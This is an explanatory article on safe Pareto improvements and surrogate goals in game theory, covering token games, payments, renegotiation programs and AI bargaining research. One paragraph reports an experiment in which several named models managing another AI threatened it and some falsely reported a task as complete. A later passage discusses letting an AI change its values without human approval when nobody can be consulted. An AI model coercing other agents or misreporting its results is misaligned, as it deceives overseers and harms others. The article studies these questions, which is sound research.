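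| Method | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffolding | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompting, with written reasoning before the answer | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Scaffolding does well here because, if the first step finds no surrogate threat, the model receives the original question with no mention of a surrogate goal. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect. Simple prompting sharply lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus, mainly because the model refused to answer more questions, but it did not lower those of GPT-4. On a test of truthfulness, only simple prompting lowered scores, and only for a few models.

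Oesterheld and colleagues favour three-step scaffolding overall. It matched responses to threats nearly as well as fine-tuning did and caused fewer side effects. It also requires no access to the model's training.

### What happens with a live opponent

The study appeared in April 2026, but Oesterheld and colleagues did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now far behind the best models. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much more accurately. They might also reason more about the fact that burning money does the user no harm, so the gap between methods may not have closed.

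The task was also easier because the only options were giving in and refusing. A real business could answer negative ads with a positive campaign of its own, which has no obvious equivalent when the rival burns money. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that would ignore a threat to burn money. In such cases, it is unclear what it would mean to respond to both threats in the same way.

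More importantly, no opponent chose which threat to make. Each scenario presented the model with a surrogate threat and usually stated its cost. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can respond in the right way, but not whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal or prefer to threaten it. It also leaves out the problem of hidden costs. In the scaffolding's second step, the model has to guess what harm the money would otherwise have paid for, and a live opponent could word the threat so that the model imagines something especially frightening. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones.

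The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* lists no newer experiment of this kind. It reports that the Center has begun its planned tests of irreversible commitments and is building a benchmark of how well models understand safe Pareto improvements, but that a staff shortage is holding back the work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the next steps for the commitment tests.

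Other researchers have tested how newer models behave when they can make threats. In *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (2026), a model manages another AI, Atlas, which politely declines to finish a task. The manager can apply more pressure, report that the task has failed, or falsely report that it is complete. Its instructions do not call for pressure. In the first round of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 made no threats and reported no false successes. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all escalated to threats, and Gemini and Grok also lied about the result.

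The non-Anthropic models were highly coercive when told they were Atlas's manager rather than its peer, though that role also made models more likely to suspect a test. The threatener in this experiment can choose its own threats, but Atlas refuses every time and has no surrogate goal to threaten.

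## Which games allow the conflict to be removed

The Demand Game contains a second copy of the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia, in which a clash does no harm. No commission would choose the actions in that copy by default, so the parliaments can remove the war by moving the whole contest there. Chicken has no second copy, and every way of swapping its two actions makes somebody worse off in at least one outcome.

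### Room for a second copy

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a method for principals whose representatives act on whatever payoffs they are assigned. The principals remove the dominated actions to get the reduced game, then look in the full table for a set of rows and columns with the same shape as the reduced game. Every outcome in that set must be at least as good for both players as its counterpart in the reduced game, and at least one must be better for at least one player.

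In the Demand Game, each country has two actions in the reduced game, DM and RM, and four in the full table. A country can map DM and RM to two different actions in the full table in 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations for the two countries. Only two of these never leave a country worse off. One changes nothing, and the other replaces DM with DL and RM with RL. This is because a lone demand by Aliceland gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0, and the only other cell that gives both countries at least as much is the one where Aliceland alone sends its leader.

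The search can be hard in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is NP-complete, which means that a proposed copy is quick to check, but finding one is as hard in the worst case as any problem whose answers are quick to check. Removing the dominated actions is easy, but placing the remaining ones is hard because moving one action changes a whole row or column of outcomes at once. The proof starts from the problem of finding a small network inside a larger one, which is already known to be hard, and writes both networks as payoff tables. Any method that always finds the copy would then also find the network. Trying every placement takes a number of steps that grows like mˡ, where m is the number of actions in the full game and l is the number in the reduced game. For the Demand Game, m is only 8 and l is only 4.

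Checking can also become hard if the principals make arbitrary assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. To show that an arrangement is safe, one has to rule out every consistent pattern of play that leaves somebody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is co-NP-complete. They also give an efficient method for a class of assumptions that includes the two used for the Demand Game, provided that the games and the correspondences between them are already listed.

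### Translating symbolic moves

The principals don't need a second copy if they can commit to translating symbols into real actions. In a token game, each representative writes "demand" or "refrain" on a slip of paper, and then both reveal their slips. The slips have no effect by themselves, but the principals have agreed in advance which real actions will follow from each pair.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, a double "demand" leads to mutual restraint. The principals also assign the representatives' payoffs, so Alice and Bob still get −3 when both demand. This method doesn't use the unarmed actions, so it also works on Chicken. If both players write "dare", both swerve and get 3 instead of −9.

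Here the principals only need one outcome that default play might reach and that is not Pareto-optimal when lotteries also count as alternatives. They can replace it without changing any other outcome, which makes the search easy. A computer can check each outcome by linear programming, a fast, standard method for maximizing a sum under constraints.

It is hard to make the assigned payoffs believable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the other side has to see much of how a representative makes decisions. They doubt that this is possible when people with a stake in the result make the decisions in their own minds. If Alice were the president of Aliceland, no contract could make her fear mutual restraint as much as she fears a war.

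### Promises that others can check only afterwards

In their earlier paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore ask what players can achieve with promises that others can verify by watching what happens. Courts and reputations can enforce such promises, and the players can bargain for themselves, with their own goals.

The simplest such promise, called disarmament, is to give up certain actions. In one example, a lawyer negotiates a contract with a layman, and each can make a high, medium or low demand. The lawyer can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and the layman can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the deal less flexible for both. By default, the lawyer adds loopholes and the layman insists on simplicity. If the lawyer publicly promises not to add any loopholes, the layman can accept a more complicated contract. Each player's payoff is then exactly 1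 higher for every combination of demands, so their reasons for demanding more or less don't change.

Deciding whether a game allows a disarmament of this kind is NP-complete. Even checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their points. Most researchers think that problem is harder than problems that can be solved efficiently but easier than NP-complete ones.

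Players can also use token games without assigned payoffs. They then care about the real result of each pair of slips, so the simple translation no longer works. If a double "demand" led to mutual restraint, "demand" would be the better move whatever the other side wrote. To preserve the incentives, the token game must be isomorphic to the reduced game in real payoffs, which means that each player's payoff v becomes m × v + b, with the same positive m and the same b in every outcome. No payoff may fall, and the players must be able to produce every new pair of payoffs, by lottery if necessary.

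The dispute over the sea passage passes this test. Its countries can turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

| Who uses a navy | Default payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
| Only the first country | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second country | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Neither | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

The countries get an expected payoff of −4 each by tossing a coin to choose between a real naval war and joint control of the passage. So if they would have fought by default, they still fight half the time.

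The Demand Game fails the test because its reduced form has three Pareto-optimal payoff pairs, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and, as explained earlier, none of them can change. For Aliceland, m × 2 + b = 2 and m × 0 + b = 0, so b is 0, m is 1, and war still has a payoff of −3. The same holds for Bobbesia. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, for any two-player game, two different Pareto-optimal pairs in the reduced game rule out an SPI of this type. The argument also rules out disarmament in the Demand Game, because players who disarm still act on their real payoffs.

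One kind of checkable promise does work on the Demand Game. If both countries can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise mutual restraint whenever both would have demanded the desert. An SPI of this kind exists whenever the reduced game has an outcome that is not Pareto-optimal, so revealed defaults are as powerful as token games with assigned payoffs. Countries can reveal their defaults with the sealed envelopes described earlier. A player's default can also be revealed if everyone knows that the player intends to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. But few governments could prove what they would have done, and a commission that expects the promise may adopt a bolder default.

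### Burning money and making payments

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended token games in real payoffs by giving the players further abilities. One is to burn money, which means destroying some of one's own payoff after the token game. This can help when one player's payoff has to stay low to preserve the incentives while the other's rises. In one of their games, an outcome pays 4 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2. The improvement has to give Player 1 more and Player 2 still nothing, which no lottery over the game's outcomes can do. Instead, the players choose a pair of dominated actions worth 5 to each, and Player 2 burns all 5.

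In a two-player game, burning money can produce an SPI only if the reduced game has at most one Pareto-optimal payoff pair. The Demand Game has three, so burning money can't produce an SPI for Aliceland and Bobbesia.

Payments between the players are more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoff to each other like money, without loss or limit. Only the total then matters, because the players can divide it as they like. But the payoffs in an outcome with the highest possible total still can't change, since one player could gain only at the other's expense. An SPI exists if no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest total. If some outcomes do, an SPI exists only if one player gets the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's best or worst in the reduced game, and the player gets a different payoff in some other outcome of that game.

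The Demand Game does not meet this condition because all its peaceful outcomes have the same total payoff of 2, the highest in the game. Aliceland and Bobbesia can each get 2, 1 or 0 in these outcomes. Payments therefore leave each side's payoff from war at −3.

The result changes if Bobbesia gets 3 instead of 2 when it alone makes a demand. That outcome is then the only one with the highest total payoff, and 3 is the most Bobbesia can get. Under Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method, each of Bobbesia's payoffs can change from v to (2/3)v + 1, while Aliceland's stay the same.

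| Who demands the desert | Default payoffs | Token game with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1.67 |

If only Aliceland writes "demand", Bobbesia takes the desert anyway and pays Aliceland 2 for it. If both write it, the countries could fight a real war with probability 3/4, show restraint otherwise, and have Aliceland pay Bobbesia 1. This is an SPI and needs no dominated actions, but it benefits only Bobbesia. Most of the wars remain, and the main effect is to give the desert to the country that values it more.

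### Selling the risk of war

Suppose the countries respond to a double "demand" with mutual restraint. They then have 8 more between them than a war would have left. They can't keep this surplus, or give it to anything they care about, without making a clash less frightening. But they can promise it to an outsider and sell the promise before they play. In the original Demand Game, the scheme by Sauerberg and Oesterheld would work as follows:

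1. The countries commit to mutual restraint whatever the slips say, and to payments that reproduce the default payoffs. If only Aliceland writes "demand", Bobbesia pays it 1, for payoffs of 2 and 0. If both write "demand", each country pays 4 to whoever holds the promise, which leaves each with −3.
2. They sell the promise, a security that pays 8 after a double "demand" and nothing otherwise, and divide the price equally.
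3. They play the token game.

The sale adds the same amount to a country's payoff in every outcome, so the incentives stay the same, and no army marches. If the buyer expects the mixed equilibrium, the chance that both countries choose "demand" is 1/16, and the security is worth 8 × 1/16 = 1/2. At that price, each country receives 1/4, which raises its expected payoff from 0.75 to 1 and the joint payoff from 1.5 to 2, the highest in the game. A buyer who puts the chance at 1 in 100 would pay only 0.08, but each country would still be 0.04 better off in every outcome.

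The scheme is an SPI if somebody pays more than nothing for the security. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume a bettor who thinks every outcome of the reduced game is possible and will pay something for a security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless all outcomes of the reduced game have the same total and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. The countries reach the highest total on average only if the bettor pays the full expected value, as several bidders with the same beliefs would in a suitable auction, and the bettor's beliefs match how the countries actually play.

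They also make three assumptions about the sale. First, the countries commit to nothing beforehand except the token game, since otherwise they could raise the price by committing to clash. Second, the bettor has no influence on play, since otherwise the bettor would have a reason to encourage a double "demand", which would earn the bettor 8. Third, the countries learn nothing about each other from the price, which a third party can ensure by keeping the money and the price secret until the game ends.

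The arrangement is safe for the countries but not for the bettor, who can lose money. It works like insurance in reverse, with the countries receiving a fixed sum at the start and paying out if things go badly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem in this, since an outsider has no stake in the dispute and no reason to misstate the odds. If no outsider will estimate the odds, two pairs of players in separate disputes can swap securities instead, so that each pair receives the other's surplus, if there is any.

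The size of the payment is a more serious obstacle. Winning the desert is worth only 2 more than yielding it, yet each country has to pay 4 if both demand it. The payment must be as bad for each country as the war would have been, and few governments could promise that much money or be trusted to hand it over.

### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The table combines the results for all 350,000 games. The last column counts only the games in which each player can gain from some SPI.

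| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where each player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Token game in real payoffs | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| The same, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| Assigned payoffs, using existing actions | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with copies of actions allowed | 7.4% | 7.4% |
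| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |

Token games with payments are far ahead in the first column, but 71 percent of their successes can benefit only one player, as in the example where Bobbesia gains and Aliceland does not. They are barely ahead of assigned payoffs with payments in the second column. They also produce the largest average gain in the players' total payoff, about 0.15, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the other methods.

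Most methods rarely succeed because they need dominated actions, which large random games seldom have. If the players also eliminate actions that are strictly worse than some random mixture of others, the success rate rises from 46 to 52 percent for token games with payments and from 9 to 13 percent for plain token games.

Real disputes differ from the random games used in the tests. Two sides dividing a fixed prize will often face outcomes with exactly the same total, which almost never happens in a random game. The ranking reverses on the Demand Game, where token games with payments fail and assigned payoffs, which had the lowest success rate in the tests, remove the war completely. The comparison also leaves out token games with assigned payoffs, which would probably have succeeded in most of the games because they need only one outcome that the players could improve on.

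### When safety has a price

Even when an SPI exists, the players may be able to do better on average by taking a risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer show this with the earlier game in which a dominated pair of actions would give each side 3.

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1: b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
| **Player 1: c** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

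Action c is strictly dominated for both players, and without it the game resembles Chicken. If the representatives would reach (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, an agreement to play c would raise each player's average from 2 to 3. But this agreement is not an SPI, because an SPI must still give 4 to whoever would have got 4. Lotteries don't help, because (3, 3) has the highest total in the game, 6, and only an arrangement that produces it every time can average 3 each.

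Players give up less for safety when default play is often wasteful. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a with probability 3/8 and has an expected payoff of 0.625. A token game with assigned payoffs could translate both (−5, −5) and (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leave the lopsided outcomes unchanged. This would raise each player's expected payoff to about 2.53, most of the way from 0.625 to 3.

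In the Demand Game, safety doesn't reduce the total at all, because only the war needs replacing.

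## Whether each side would agree to remove the conflict

Both parliaments must agree to replace the war, and either may refuse an arrangement that would benefit it. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies three obstacles. The countries may want different safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). A country that signs may demand more because it knows a clash will be harmless. A country may also stay out of the arrangement and bargain harder against a neighbour willing to join.

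### Choosing among several improvements

The unarmed half of the original Demand Game provides only one SPI, but Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a variant with two. Each country gets an extra action, DL′, which works like DL except that if both countries choose it, Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. The parliaments can now replace war with equal sharing, worth 1 to each country, or with annexation, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Aliceland prefers annexation, while Bobbesia prefers sharing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

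They reply that a country can gain without winning this argument. It can accept any SPI the other side proposes, as long as no further SPI would improve on the proposal. Bobbesia would then get 0 or 1 after a double demand, both much better than −3.

If both countries are this accommodating, they still need a rule for choosing, such as a coin toss. Suppose each parliament either insists on its favourite or accepts both, and they sign nothing if both insist. The table gives the payoffs when both insist.

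| | Bobbesia insists on sharing | Bobbesia accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland insists on annexation** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland accepts either** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, so the parliaments face the same kind of problem as their commissions. But they have less to gain by insisting, relative to what they would lose if both did. In the mixed equilibrium, Aliceland insists with probability 1/7 and Bobbesia with probability 1/9, so they fail to agree one time in 63. If default play ends in war one time in 16, the overall chance of war falls to about one in 1,000.

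The reply fails if the parliaments can also use lotteries that include invasions. Aliceland could propose that if both countries make demands, an unarmed Bobbesia is invaded with probability 0.6, and there is a peaceful annexation otherwise. Aliceland would expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. Bobbesia would expect 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3, which is what it gets from war. The proposal is an SPI, and no other lottery over the game's outcomes could help one country without hurting the other. A fully accommodating Bobbesia would therefore have to accept it, even though it would gain nothing.

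Oesterheld and Conitzer say only that in many cases all such SPIs benefit everyone. Bobbesia can protect itself by rejecting any replacement that is worse for it than yielding, which gives it a payoff of 0. Peaceful annexation is then the best proposal for Aliceland that Bobbesia would accept.

A country sometimes can't tell which of two SPIs it prefers. Suppose that, in a different game, one SPI adds 4 to each country's payoff after a clash, while another adds 0.5 after every other outcome. The first is better on average if the chance of a clash is above 1/9. To choose between them, a country needs a forecast of default play, which SPIs were supposed to make unnecessary. It would still gain from accepting either one.

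Two countries in identical positions may find it easier to agree, since equal sharing is the natural choice. Agreement is harder when one side is stronger. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that two sides could disagree about the odds in a lottery for disputed territory. One might insist on odds that match its chance of winning the war, and the other on even odds. If neither gives way, they may still fight.

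Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured the problem in their random games. They treated choosing an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the players fall back on the original game if they disagree, and calculated what share of its largest possible gain each player would keep under the other's favourite SPI. In the variant with DL′, annexation would give Bobbesia three quarters of its largest possible gain, and sharing would give Aliceland four fifths of its own.

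Of the methods compared, assigned payoffs without payments caused the least disagreement. The players' favourite SPIs coincided most often, and when they differed, each player kept a larger share under the other's favourite. Payments made agreement harder with every method because they let the players redistribute the gains. When an SPI can benefit only one player, as is common with token games and payments, the other gains nothing by signing. So the abilities that make SPIs more common also give the players more to disagree about. Each SPI was valued as if every outcome of the reduced game were equally likely, which only roughly approximates how people would play.

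### Demanding more because of the safety net

Even if the sides agree on an SPI, one of them may demand more because of it. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource worth 100. Incompatible demands would normally destroy all of it, but with the SPI each side would still get 40. A thinks B will demand 40 with probability two-thirds and 50 with probability one-third.

Without the SPI, demanding 60 brings A an average of 2/3 × 60 = 40, so A does better to demand 50, which is compatible with either demand. With the SPI, demanding 60 brings an average of 2/3 × 60 + 1/3 × 40 = 53.3, so A demands 60. If B in fact demands 50, the results are as follows:

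| | B joins the SPI | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **A demands 60** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A demanded 60 only when B joined, B would do better to refuse and get 50. Participation independence rules this out by requiring that A's demand not depend on whether B joins, so joining can't weaken B's bargaining position, as the Center on Long-Term Risk argues.

But A could still demand 60 in both cases. B would then gain by joining, since it would get 40 instead of 0, but it would have got 50 if A had not counted on the SPI. Foreknowledge independence rules this out too, because A would have demanded 50 if it had known beforehand that B would refuse.

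B could try to enforce this stricter requirement by refusing to agree to an SPI with anyone who violates it. If A expected the refusal, A would demand 50. But if A has already fixed its demand at 60, refusing leaves B 40 worse off, so B needs some way to make its policy credible.

The Center finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One argument is that it protects a developer whose AI meets others that won't use SPIs, because it keeps the developer's preparation for SPIs from making conflict with those AIs more likely.

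The requirement also affects when to adopt a surrogate goal. In the earlier example of the business owner, an agent that minds burned money as much as negative ads is equally ready to give in to either threat. But if the owner sets the agent's policy in advance, knowing that the rival will only burn money, the owner has no reason to let the agent give in. The surrogate goal then stops deflecting threats.

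The agent may therefore need to adopt the surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly it should bargain, so that whoever decides has something to lose from surrogate threats. This could be difficult for AI developers because choices made early in training may already influence how the system will bargain. The Center wants to find out which of these choices a developer would have to leave to a successor that already has the surrogate goal.

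### Protecting a side whose opponent refuses

A side that offers to soften a conflict may worry that its opponent will refuse the offer and exploit its willingness to compromise. Renegotiation programs address this worry by softening the conflict only if the opponent does the same.

In the earlier example of two AI systems choosing a successor's values, A's base program demands 50 percent, and B's demands 80 percent and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. Each system puts its base program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

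1. Check whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If it hasn't, follow the base program.
2. If it has, work out what the two base programs would do against each other. Here the demands add up to 130 percent, so B would trigger the device.
3. If that result is wasteful, propose a replacement that is better for both sides. Here both propose that each side try to seize control without the device.
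4. If the proposals match, carry out the replacement. Otherwise, do what the base programs would have done.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows when a side should want to add renegotiation to its base program. Both sides do better if they propose the same replacement. If their proposals differ, or the opponent doesn't renegotiate, the side follows its base program. Adding renegotiation therefore never hurts, provided that opponents who don't reach a deal treat the renegotiation program exactly as they would have treated the base program alone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe this condition as certainty that renegotiation won't be punished.

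This result assumes only that each side does what is best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The two sides don't have to be in equilibrium or agree about what default play would be. But they still have to propose the same replacement, so the selection problem remains.

### A guarantee without agreeing on one improvement

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve the selection problem by letting each program accept a whole set of replacements. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

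Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to yield to a firm demand. If both insist, the meeting fails. Their programs then compare the sets of results each would accept in place of this failure. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks a result that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap.

The first assistant can safely accept any replacement that gives the second principal exactly 1 and its own principal at least 1. The second principal would also get 1 by conceding completely and meeting in slot 1, so the second assistant gains nothing by insisting on one of these replacements. If the second assistant follows the same policy, the only replacements both can safely accept give each principal 1, and the principals meet in slot 3.

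Suppose the first assistant also accepts a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each principal. The second assistant might otherwise have agreed to slot 1, but could then reject it and hold out for the coin toss. To avoid losing good deals this way, each program can make its set depend on the other side's program and add the modest replacements only where it would otherwise do badly.

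The general theorem is that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each side is willing to add replacements of this kind. If both add them, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In a simple division problem, neither side then does worse than if it had conceded everything. Macé and colleagues apply the result to nuclear deterrence: if both powers would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation.

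In the full Demand Game, the guarantee allows a payoff worse than war, because an invasion is Pareto-optimal and each country's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is therefore −5. The parliaments first have to rule out invasions, for example by considering only the armed half of the game. The lowest payoff is then 0, which a country gets by yielding. A double demand could, for instance, close the desert to both countries, which would improve on war by 3 for each, three quarters of the gain from sharing the desert.

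The theorem limits the damage from a clash but not how often the sides clash. If both countries get 0 when both demand the desert, neither can do worse by demanding it. If the other country demands it too, a country gets 0 whether or not it demands. If the other refrains, it gets 2 by demanding instead of 1. If both commissions reacted by demanding every time, each country would get 0, less than the 0.75 it expected in the original mixed equilibrium. The programs satisfy participation independence because the two sides choose them independently, but they can still violate foreknowledge independence.

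DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that the guarantee can't be made much stronger, even if the sides renegotiate many times and improve on the previous result in every round. Each side may make only tiny concessions because it believes the other will eventually offer it almost everything. If both sides do this, they end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

### Objections to the guarantee

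The guarantee depends on each side believing that its opponent won't respond to the added replacements by bargaining harder. The argument for this belief is that the opponent would have no reason to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three developers of the theorem worked, now lists two objections.

The argument assumes that bargainers respond to the details of each other's programs. But they may prefer to rely on rough facts, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because they fear that an opponent could exploit a more detailed response. A country that doesn't use SPIs might then make larger demands of every country that does, however carefully each had written its program.

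The other objection is that the published program offers its fallback too freely. Suppose the second assistant would have accepted the coin toss because the alternative was no meeting. Once the first assistant's program offers slot 3 as a fallback to any program of the same general type, the second can reject everything except slot 2 and still get 1. The first principal may then get 1 instead of 2. The natural repair is to offer the fallback only to an opponent that doesn't bargain harder because of it. An opponent that did would lose the fallback, so it would have no reason to bargain harder. The Center thinks this repair looks straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

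The theorem also requires that each side know the other's payoffs and be able to read the other's program. In particular, A must be able to check what B would have demanded if A had refused to renegotiate, which may be possible only if both sides bargain through software.

The theorem also assumes that the sides commit independently of each other. In practice, one side may announce its program first to influence the other. In unpublished work, the Center found that the main argument does not seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but it wants to check this more carefully. Advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs and reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself, and the theorem does not cover this.

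### Better than the default is not always best

An SPI is at least as good for each side as default play, but a side may have a better option. Suppose Aliceland's commission would yield by default and Bobbesia's would demand the desert. Aliceland then gets 0 with or without the SPI. If Aliceland could instead publicly bind its commission to DM before Bobbesia gave any orders, Bobbesia would yield and Aliceland would get 2.

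Oesterheld raised this problem in an essay on what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the original theory starts with a particular set of default strategies, in which the representatives play the true game. The SPI is better for everyone than each of these strategies. That gives a parliament a reason to choose the SPI over the default, but not over strategies outside the original set.

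The matching programs described earlier offer a partial answer. If Bobbesia has submitted a program that plays DM against anyone who doesn't join, Aliceland can't gain by submitting a different program. But under the folk theorems, similar programs can support many other outcomes, including one in which Aliceland always gets the desert, so Aliceland still needs a reason to prefer the SPI to those outcomes.

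Renegotiation offers a more general answer because a side can add it to any program. Aliceland can order its commission to demand the desert and also agree to replace the war if Bobbesia has done the same, so it doesn't have to choose between a hard line and an SPI. Any other strategy Aliceland considers has a version with renegotiation that should be at least as good. This closes the gap only if the beliefs that make renegotiation attractive are reasonable, so the objections to those beliefs matter here too.

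Oesterheld has also suggested that an agent first decide whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only afterwards consider other commitments. In that first decision, the agent compares having the surrogate goal with not having it, instead of with every possible hard-line strategy. But this works only if the agent postpones the other commitments, which is another reason to adopt surrogate goals early.

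### How early commitments could rule out an agreement

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any special effort. It worries that people or early AI systems will make this impossible by mistake, either by removing the other side's reason to agree, for example by demanding more because an SPI seems possible, or by removing their own ability to carry out an SPI.

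A sensible safety rule, such as forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, could have the second effect. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if one would make later conflicts less destructive. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether anyone is left to ask, and a cautious developer might not want to leave those judgements to it.

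A side that commits hastily, as in the race to demand 60 percent, may make a commitment that is incompatible with any SPI. But if SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on once one side has moved first, a side that waits could also lose the chance to agree on one. The Center therefore doesn't recommend delaying all commitments. It warns that training models to be more hesitant could delay the commitments that make SPIs possible.

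The Center's research agenda, published in April 2026, concentrates on clear mistakes by models. Besides the tests of irreversible commitments described earlier, the Center plans to look for models that misunderstand what an SPI is, reject one because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, or treat disputed questions in the theory as settled. Its informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. It also admits that clear mistakes may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and that results for current models may not apply to later ones.

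The Center also plans to collect scenarios in which developers lose the option of using SPIs, and to turn them into a short checklist for people and AI systems. It might drop the checklist if most of the risk comes from races to commit, which a checklist would do little to slow. It also plans to persuade AI companies to take easy precautions, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data.

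In its update on the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported new material explaining the game theory, but no repaired version of the guarantee. It was short of staff and set up a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire.
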